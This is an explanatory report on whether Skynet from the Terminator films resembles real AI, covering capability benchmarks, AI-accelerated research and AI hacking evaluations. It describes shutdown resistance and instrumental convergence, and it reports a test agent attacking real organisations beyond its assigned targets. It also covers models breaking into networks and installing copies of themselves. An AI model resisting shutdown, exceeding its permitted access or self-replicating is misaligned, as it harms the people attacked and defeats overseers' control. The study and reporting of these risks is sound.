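# Is Skynet a plausible model for a real near-future AI system?

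## What is Skynet, and what would make it a plausible model?

Skynet is the fictional artificial intelligence that fights humanity in the *Terminator* films, which the director James Cameron and the producer Gale Anne Hurd began in 1984. In the story, the United States puts Skynet in charge of its strategic defences. Skynet becomes self-aware, and when its operators try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with machines. Five more films, a television series and an animated series followed, and the name became shorthand for any AI that turns on its makers. This report leaves out the time travel that drives most of the plots because it has nothing to do with AI.

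Whether a real system could resemble Skynet depends on which film's Skynet someone has in mind, and on what they want the model for.

### The Skynet of 1984 and 1991

Audiences of the first film never see Skynet and only hear about it from Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029 who is partly repeating hearsay ("They say it got smart"). Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes* reproduces the dialogue in which he describes a set of defence network computers, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". They became "a new order of intelligence", now called a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Skynet then judged all people to be a threat, including its own side, and decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate them. After the nuclear war, automated factories produced patrol machines, and a few prisoners were kept alive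 in camps to load bodies.

In the first film, Skynet is a military computer. Reese tells the police questioning him that a company named Cyberdyne Systems built it for SAC-NORAD, according to Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*. SAC was Strategic Air Command, which then ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and NORAD is the joint US-Canadian command that watches for an attack.

Skynet's motive changed during the writing. In *Terminator*, the prose outline that preceded the screenplay, the computer holds people in contempt and decides to be rid of "the folly that was Man" and set up a better order of its own (Cameron, 1982). In the film, it sees people as a danger. Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* connects the film with Ronald Reagan's presidency and his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. The link to the Initiative helps explain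 how audiences saw the film more than how the story originated, because Cameron dated his outline July 1982 and Reagan didn't announce the programme until March 1983.

In the second film, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a captured and reprogrammed Terminator gives the fullest account of Skynet's rise. Burton, Koenig and colleagues transcribed the scene in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) as a case study for students. An engineer at Cyberdyne creates a revolutionary microprocessor. Within three years the company is the largest supplier of military computers, and stealth bombers fitted with them fly uncrewed with a perfect record. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet. The system goes online on 4 August 1997, the military removes human decisions from strategic defence, and Skynet "begins to learn at a geometric rate". It becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m.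 Eastern time on 29 August, and its operators panic and try to shut it down.

Skynet responds by firing American missiles at Russia, although the two countries are by then on good terms. It does this because the people trying to switch it off live in the United States, where American missiles are not aimed, and a Russian counterstrike will kill them. Skynet needs command of only one country's arsenal, because under nuclear deterrence Russia will retaliate with its own.

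Geometric growth means multiplication by the same factor in each period. The film gives no rate, but a quantity that doubled every day would grow about 33 million-fold in the 25 days between the two dates. The speed matters to the plot because nobody has time to notice and think.

People make most of the early decisions in this account. They remove the crews from the bombers and humans from the launch decision, and they deploy a system that keeps learning after deployment. Burton and colleagues build their classroom questions around those choices, asking whether deploying Skynet was rational, given its flawless record up to then, and whether it had to be a learning system at all. They also point out how many people are involved in such a project (clients, engineers, testers, legislators, the officials who run it) and how hard it would be to say which of them is responsible.

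### Later versions

The sequels update Skynet to match the technology of their day. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), it is software that a military research office developed to make strategic decisions and protect defence computers. It leaks onto the internet disguised as a virus. The officers in charge then order Skynet to remove the virus, in effect giving it free access to their systems so that it can delete itself. The heroes look for a central computer to destroy but discover that none exists, because Skynet runs on thousands of servers around the world. The Space.com essay *'Terminator 3'* credits the film's writers with seeing what a permanently connected world offered the story.

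*Terminator Salvation* (2009) takes place in 2018, after the war. Skynet controls territory with fortified factories and laboratories, and its flying, swimming and walking machines patrol the area between them and carry captives to camps. It also deceives the human resistance by letting it discover a radio signal that supposedly switches the machines off, then uses the signal to find and sink the submarine that houses the resistance's commanders.

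In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet is a consumer operating system that will link every device on the internet, and the armed forces are also preparing to adopt it. Much of the public is eager to have it. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) replaces Skynet with Legion, an AI developed for cyberwarfare. The heroes of the 1991 film did prevent Skynet, but Legion causes much the same catastrophe some decades later.

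So "Skynet" covers at least three rather different machines: a military computer with launch authority, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, and a government of factories and robots. Someone who calls a real system "Skynet" may mean any of them. For example, a new self-steering warship is a little like the third machine but nothing like the second.

### Six features

Together, the films give Skynet six features that can be checked against the real world. The last column of the table lists what a real counterpart would require.

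| Feature | In the films | What a real counterpart would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General intelligence that grows very fast | From online to self-aware in 25 days (1991) | A system that can learn and do nearly any intellectual task, and that improves within days or weeks with little human work |
| Control of all networked machines | "Hooked into everything" (1984); a virus (2003); an operating system (2015) | One system that can command computers belonging to many owners, and keep them when the owners try to take them back |
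| One conscious mind | Self-awareness (1991); a single will behind a worldwide machine force (2009) | Many machines that think and act as one subject, and that have experiences |
| Resistance to shutdown, then hostility | A nuclear attack in answer to the pulled plug (1991) | A system that works against being switched off without instructions to do so, and goes on to attack people in general |
| Nuclear launch authority | The military removes human decisions from strategic defence (1991) | A state that lets a machine order a launch, or a system that can obtain a launch by intrusion or deception |
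| Robot armies that it supplies itself | Automated factories (1984); fortress-factories (2009) | Machines that fight, and mines, power stations, plants and repair shops that run without people |

The third feature combines group mind and phenomenal consciousness, which need separate tests because a tightly coordinated swarm of machines might have no experiences, and a single machine might be conscious. A group mind is many separate machines or agents that think and act as one subject with shared goals and memory. Phenomenal consciousness means having subjective experiences. The franchise itself is inconsistent about whether Skynet is a group mind. In the comic *The Terminator: Tempest*, the resistance destroys Skynet's master control, but its separate complexes carry on fighting.

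The films' term "self-aware" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Skynet now has experiences, or only that it can represent itself as something people can turn off. The plot needs only the second meaning. Burton and colleagues ask why self-awareness frightened Skynet's creators, and whether some other new capability would eventually have frightened them as much. If so, the story would work without Skynet being conscious.

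The other features depend more on each other. A technician could switch off a hostile system that had no access to weapons. A system that won a nuclear war without factories of its own would have destroyed the electricity grid it runs on. Launch authority is dangerous even without the others, because a machine with almost no intelligence could start a war by misreading a sensor.

### How people make and run an AI system today

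In the films, Cyberdyne's breakthrough is a chip. Chips matter a great deal to present-day AI systems too, but these systems get their abilities from training, which looks little like anything in the films.

Most of the AI systems in the news are built on a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and other data to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and do tasks. The network is a long calculation that turns text, represented as numbers, into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The computer does this by multiplying and adding those numbers together with an enormous set of other numbers stored in the model.

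The stored numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. Training software runs a passage through the network and checks, at each point, what probability *p* the network gave to the word that came next. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*. If the passage is "the cat sat on the mat" and the network gave "mat" a probability of 10%, the error is about 2.3; at 50% it is about 0.7, and at 100% it is zero. The software uses calculus to work out which way to nudge each stored number to make the error slightly smaller, then nudges them all. It repeats this over trillions of words. Grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning help with prediction, so the network comes to reproduce them.

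A network at this stage only continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions. They use examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests. This training makes behaviour that scores well more likely. Programmers don't write the resulting behaviour as rules, and nobody can yet fully work it out from the network's stored numbers, so developers learn what a model does largely by trying it. Sometimes the scoring rewards something a little different from what the developers wanted. This can lead to misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

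The stored numbers, called the model weights, are kept in a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who has them and enough suitable hardware can run a copy. For the largest models, the hardware is the harder part to get. They need many specialised chips working together, usually in a data centre, a building that houses thousands of chips along with their power supply and cooling. One set of weights there serves many users at once, in separate sessions that share no information unless someone connects them.

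A model's weights usually stay fixed while it runs. Within a session, the model can use whatever the user has typed, and software can save notes for a later session, but lasting changes to the weights require more training. The Skynet of 1991, by contrast, learns while it operates. This difference reflects current practice, and a developer could train a real system while it is in use.

A language model on its own only produces output. It becomes an AI agent when someone gives it tools, such as a browser or a command line, and lets it take many steps towards a goal. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its website is down. A controlling program, which is ordinary software and not part of the model, sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command in text, perhaps to open the error log. The controlling program carries out the command and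 adds the result to the session. The model reads the log and produces the next command, and the cycle repeats, possibly for hundreds of steps. The agent's reach depends on the accounts, passwords and connections that people have given it, and on any security holes it can exploit. An operator can stop the agent by ending the controlling program or cutting the power to the chips, but this doesn't stop another copy of the same weights running in another building.

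In these terms, the Skynet of 1991 is an agent whose weights keep changing while it runs and whose tools include the missile force.

### What "plausible model" can mean

People who argue over whether Skynet is realistic are often answering different questions. One is whether the events could happen. Skynet as a forecast says that a state will build such a system, that it will become far more capable than its operators expect, that they will fail to stop it, and that nuclear war and robot armies will follow. Relevant evidence includes measurements of what AI systems can do and how quickly that changes, the rules that nuclear powers set for their own launch decisions, and the state of robotics and automated industry. (That 29 August 1997 passed quietly is no evidence either way, since nobody offered the date as a prediction.)

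A forecast of this kind is demanding because all its parts have to come true together. If, for illustration, each of the six features had an independent 50% chance of arriving, the chance of all six would be 0.5⁶, or under 2%. The features are surely not independent, since a system with the first would be more likely to have several of the others, and this raises the figure. But the chance of all six can never exceed the chance of the least likely one.

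Skynet can also be read as an explanation of why an AI would turn on people. In this explanation, a system comes to treat its own shutdown as an obstacle, acts to prevent it, and ends up treating people in general as the problem. This could be right even about systems that have no access to weapons. Researchers can test parts of the sequence by giving a model the means to avoid being switched off, varying its goals and instructions, and recording what it does. They can also study incidents in which deployed agents did things that nobody had asked for. The explanation also has a theoretical side, the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

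The Skynet model could also be wrong even if automated systems do serious damage in other ways. Burton and colleagues compare Skynet with the stock market "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015, in which high-speed trading programs reacted to unusual conditions and set off a feedback loop that cost billions of dollars. Those programs had no self-awareness or hostility. Flash crashes are a reason to worry about fast automation without human oversight, which is part of the 1991 story, but not about a machine defending itself.

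Finally, Skynet can serve as a picture that quickly conveys to the public that advanced AI might be dangerous. Cameron has used the films this way. Such a picture can be useful without being accurate. Teachers still draw the atom as a small solar system, a century after physicists gave up that model, because it prepares beginners for the next lesson. The picture does harm if it misleads people, for instance if they watch for red-eyed robots and ignore software, or if they dismiss a sober warning because it reminds them of a film. Finding out whether the comparison helps or misleads requires surveys and experiments on what people believe and support after hearing it, rather than facts about missiles and factories.

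## How close is today's AI to Skynet's general intelligence?

The best AI systems of late 2026 do many kinds of intellectual work as well as a skilled professional, but they don't have Skynet's general intelligence. They are strongest where a computer can check the answer, and much weaker where someone has to judge the quality of the work. They are improving fast, partly because developers now use them to build their successors. Researchers disagree about how far that process will go.

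No single test measures general intelligence, but two measurements cover parts of it. One measures how well a model handles a kind of problem it hasn't seen before, and the other measures how long a task it can finish.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of this first ability, released one called ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model at the time scored about 0.5%.

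The Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) on 3 September, the day OpenAI began rolling out the model. The two tests used different harnesses, the programs that show the model the state of the game and carry out its moves. The lower score came from the Foundation's standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike. The higher score came from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of the session available to the model when it chooses its next move. A long game fills up that record, so the harness has to keep the useful parts and drop or shorten the rest.

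So a good part of Astra's trouble with these games was keeping track of a long session, and ordinary software around the model fixed that. The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, which had no such help. The higher one is more relevant to what a deployed system could do, since anyone deploying it would use the best harness they had. Neither figure shows general intelligence, since the games are short and self-contained, with a definite way to win, and the Foundation doesn't claim otherwise. But the jump from 0.5% in half a year is a good reason not to treat today's failures on a test as permanent.

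### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of the second ability is the time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all self-contained and all with results that a computer can mark. METR pays experienced people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent built on the model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it got its marks by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

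P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the problem, and an employee who already knew the code would often need less time. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

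*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR has too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January collection would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its success curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move the crossing point by many hours.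 The human times also contain errors. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for these errors might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty in human completion times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

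On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and exponential growth continues on some abilities.

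### Where the models fall short

A success rate of 50% would be a poor basis for running a country's defences, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, based on METR's older task collection. In the formula above, these two figures give a shallow slope, with a β of about 0.4. The model would have roughly a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the seven-second figure only illustrates how slowly reliability rises as tasks get shorter.

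Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from measurement error. Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans probably inflate the strongest models' 50% horizons and tend to lower their 80% horizons, the latter by perhaps a fifth, METR estimates. The 80% horizon has also grown a lot since, to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Outside software and mathematics, horizons have been far shorter. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models saw poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Those models are now a year old and horizons have surely risen, but a general intelligence wouldn't have such large gaps between kinds of work.

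AI agents also struggle with open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

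Developers find it hard to train this kind of judgment. Training can automatically reward programs that pass their tests, thousands of times an hour, but it can't reward the choice of a research direction this way because that choice may take a year to prove right or wrong.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often its agents succeed at research tasks in its own laboratory. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, 35% at launching one, and 25% at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete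 can contain mistakes that people then spend a lot of time correcting. Such mistakes make it harder to leave an agent unsupervised.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmarks would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the discrepancy arises because METR times people who are new to a task, whereas an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, so the same work can count as an hour on one scale and a few minutes on the other. Naam allows for this and notes that a factor of ten is too small to explain the whole gap.

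New models don't improve evenly either. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest leading model in early December, was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. That is one heavy user's impression, but a single intelligence score wouldn't show this kind of unevenness.

### "Learns at a geometric rate"

The phrase from the 1991 film is a fair description of the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January figures give a doubling every 89 days from 2024 on. What doesn't fit is the speed. Over the 25 days that Skynet takes to become self-aware, a quantity that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of

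2^(25/89) ≈ 1.21

or about 21%. A model that could handle a ten-hour task when Skynet went online would manage a twelve-hour one by the day of the war. For a thousandfold gain, the horizon would need almost exactly ten doublings in those 25 days, one every two and a half days. That is about 35 times the measured rate, at which a thousandfold gain takes nearly two and a half years.

A thousandfold longer time horizon wouldn't mean a thousandfold more intelligence. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are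 tenfold gains. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have required little improvement in ability.

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so large improvements also arrive in steps, when a developer finishes a new training run. These steps can come close together. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models, one that finished training in July 2026, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

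Between training runs, people can improve a system by giving it better tools or saved notes. Such additions can matter a lot: on the same day, Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 percentage points because of a change in harness. These gains can be sudden, and in that respect they resemble the film more than training does. But they don't obviously compound, because once a model has a good way to save notes, adding a second one helps much less.

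### AI that helps build better AI

A real system could come closer to Skynet's pace through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of the next AI. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a loop in which a company hands a large share of its programming and experiments to its model, and the next, better model arrives sooner. That model takes over more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round leaves people less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor. In its strictest sense, recursive self-improvement means that the AI designs and develops its successor with no human help.

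Whether the loop runs away depends on how much each round shortens the next. Suppose the first new model takes six months and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, never exceeds twelve. If each round takes 90% as long as the last, the limit is five years. If the remaining problems get harder faster than the models get better at solving them, the rounds grow longer and progress slows. Real rounds also have a minimum length, which this calculation leaves out, because a training run occupies a data centre for weeks and experiments have to finish before anyone can learn from them.

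Anthropic has more evidence than any other company on how close today's AI is to Skynet's general intelligence. In September it reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The same month, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. Anthropic has set two years of progress in one year as the threshold by which it plans to have tighter security and closer monitoring of its own development work.

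Then METR published the results of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the factor was 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

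Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The remaining evidence is open to doubt. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index favours work that is easy to check. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster by comparison. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the speed-up.

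Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls, where they estimated that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and even a real twelvefold gain wouldn't necessarily speed up a company nearly that much. If people did half of their work 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed, they would finish all of it only about 1.8 times as fast.

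A doubling would still be a large change, and it makes the early stage of the loop hard to dismiss. The later stage, in which AI does the research alone, hasn't begun. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people, although METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon contribute more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Twice the pace would cut an 89-day doubling time to about 45 days, and growth over the film's 25 days would rise from 21% to 48%.

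### Fast and slow forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway progress. He now expects the intelligence explosion, a very rapid version of the loop, in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In the same article, Ajeya Cotra of METR says some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. They base this on the long run of exponential growth, the recent acceleration, and METR's failure to find anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months. The last point is the weakest, because METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and says it isn't confident in its conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The article also reports that most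 people in this circle still think the extreme risks are years away, not months.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and he called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He may have had a commercial motive to exaggerate, since Anthropic was preparing to offer its shares to the public, but he doesn't seem to have overstated the speed of progress. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration of its AI development.

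Some sceptics doubt that the present kind of model can reach human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that language models are not a viable path to it. He has long argued that text carries too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that a system needs an internal model of that world to predict what its actions will do. The poor results on coffee-making fit his view. However, developers no longer train models on text alone. The models also practise tasks by trial and error, and Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, which requires some ability to predict the results of its own moves. But those games are played on grids of coloured squares, so the results leave LeCun's claim about the physical world largely untested.

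Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed in September that Astra amounts to general intelligence. He has long argued that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training data and break down on unfamiliar ones, so higher scores mostly reflect wider training. Those who expect fast progress answer that fewer and fewer problems remain unfamiliar, and ARC-AGI-3, which was built to be unfamiliar, stayed difficult for only six months. Marcus can point to METR's November results, in which the models stayed weak on the tasks that can't be marked automatically and that they therefore can't easily practice.

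Naam, by contrast, accepts that the models are useful and improving, and disputes only the rate. He concedes the standard reply that exponential growth soon closes a large gap. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one every four months. But he finds that between June and October the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmarks would predict, and if that continues the gap will widen. OpenAI's own figures for harder tasks give the other side more support, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour work doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if models are getting better at difficult tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones.

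This disagreement is about how many years it will take to build a system with Skynet's general intelligence. Kokotajlo thinks one could exist by the end of 2027, while LeCun thinks it will need methods that nobody has yet made work. Even on Cotra's naive reading of the evidence, what takes 25 days in the film would take a year.

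## Could one AI take control of every networked machine?

An AI probably couldn't take control of every networked machine, but it could plausibly take over a great many. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI might hijack "the entire internet" within a year by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Models can already break into some company networks without human help, and in laboratory tests they have installed working AI models on other computers. To match Skynet, though, an AI would also have to keep control of those computers when their owners tried to take them back, find enough hardware to run on, and operate millions of devices that work in different ways.

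### Breaking in

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one, The Last Ones, which imitates a company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

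A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

The Last Ones is an easier target than most real networks. The models started with access to it and weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The network had no defensive software, and nobody was defending it. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

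AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately weak route in. It published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target computers in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

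Zero Energy still lacked some of the defences of a well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automated protection software but no security staff to respond to an attack, one Windows security feature was off, and its software updates dated from before September. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards, and a configuration error put the models further inside the network than AISI intended.

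Other differences may have made the range harder than a real network. It was small and had none of the forgotten old equipment that many organisations still run and that often gives attackers an easy way in. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the range may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he doesn't think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

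Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, got a more reassuring result in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Both findings can be true, because "hardened" covers a wide range of defences and Irregular's toughest targets may have been better protected than Zero Energy. Nobody has published a test of these models against a network with an alert human security team.

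### Attacks on real organisations

AI agents have also attacked real targets during tests. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with something that other organisations rely on in order to reach them.

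AISI had given the agent access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, so the incident is weak evidence of what the public version would do. It does show that an agent in a test can go beyond its assigned targets and act against real ones. AISI's monitoring caught it, so it was far from an uncontrolled spread.

Criminals and government hackers now use AI agents to break into systems. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects language models to hacking tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some attackers using it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services.

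These campaigns give a rough idea of how often such attacks succeed outside a laboratory. In October, attackers used ARTEX to try to get into more than 2,250 customer systems through a single backup service. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* says investigators identified at least 162 compromised systems, or about 7%. Reports disagree about another campaign, by a Chinese espionage group. iAfrica says the group targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, whereas The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says it breached about 140 in 11 days. Even if the higher figure is right, many of the targets were not breached.

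The US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving AI tools. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency found that these tools let attackers work faster and try more targets, but that the techniques and weaknesses are familiar. Ordinary precautions therefore still work against these attacks.

### Spreading and staying

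Malicious software can spread extremely fast without any intelligence. In January 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) named Slammer began spreading across the internet. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90% of the machines vulnerable to it. It clogged networks, knocked out cash machines and disrupted flights.

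But Slammer infected only about 75,000 computers, fewer than one in a thousand of those then online. It depended on a single flaw in one company's database software, so it could not infect computers without that software.

An AI might overcome this limit by finding a different way into each machine. Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether models could break into a computer, install a working AI model there and have that copy attack the next machine. Within 12 months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

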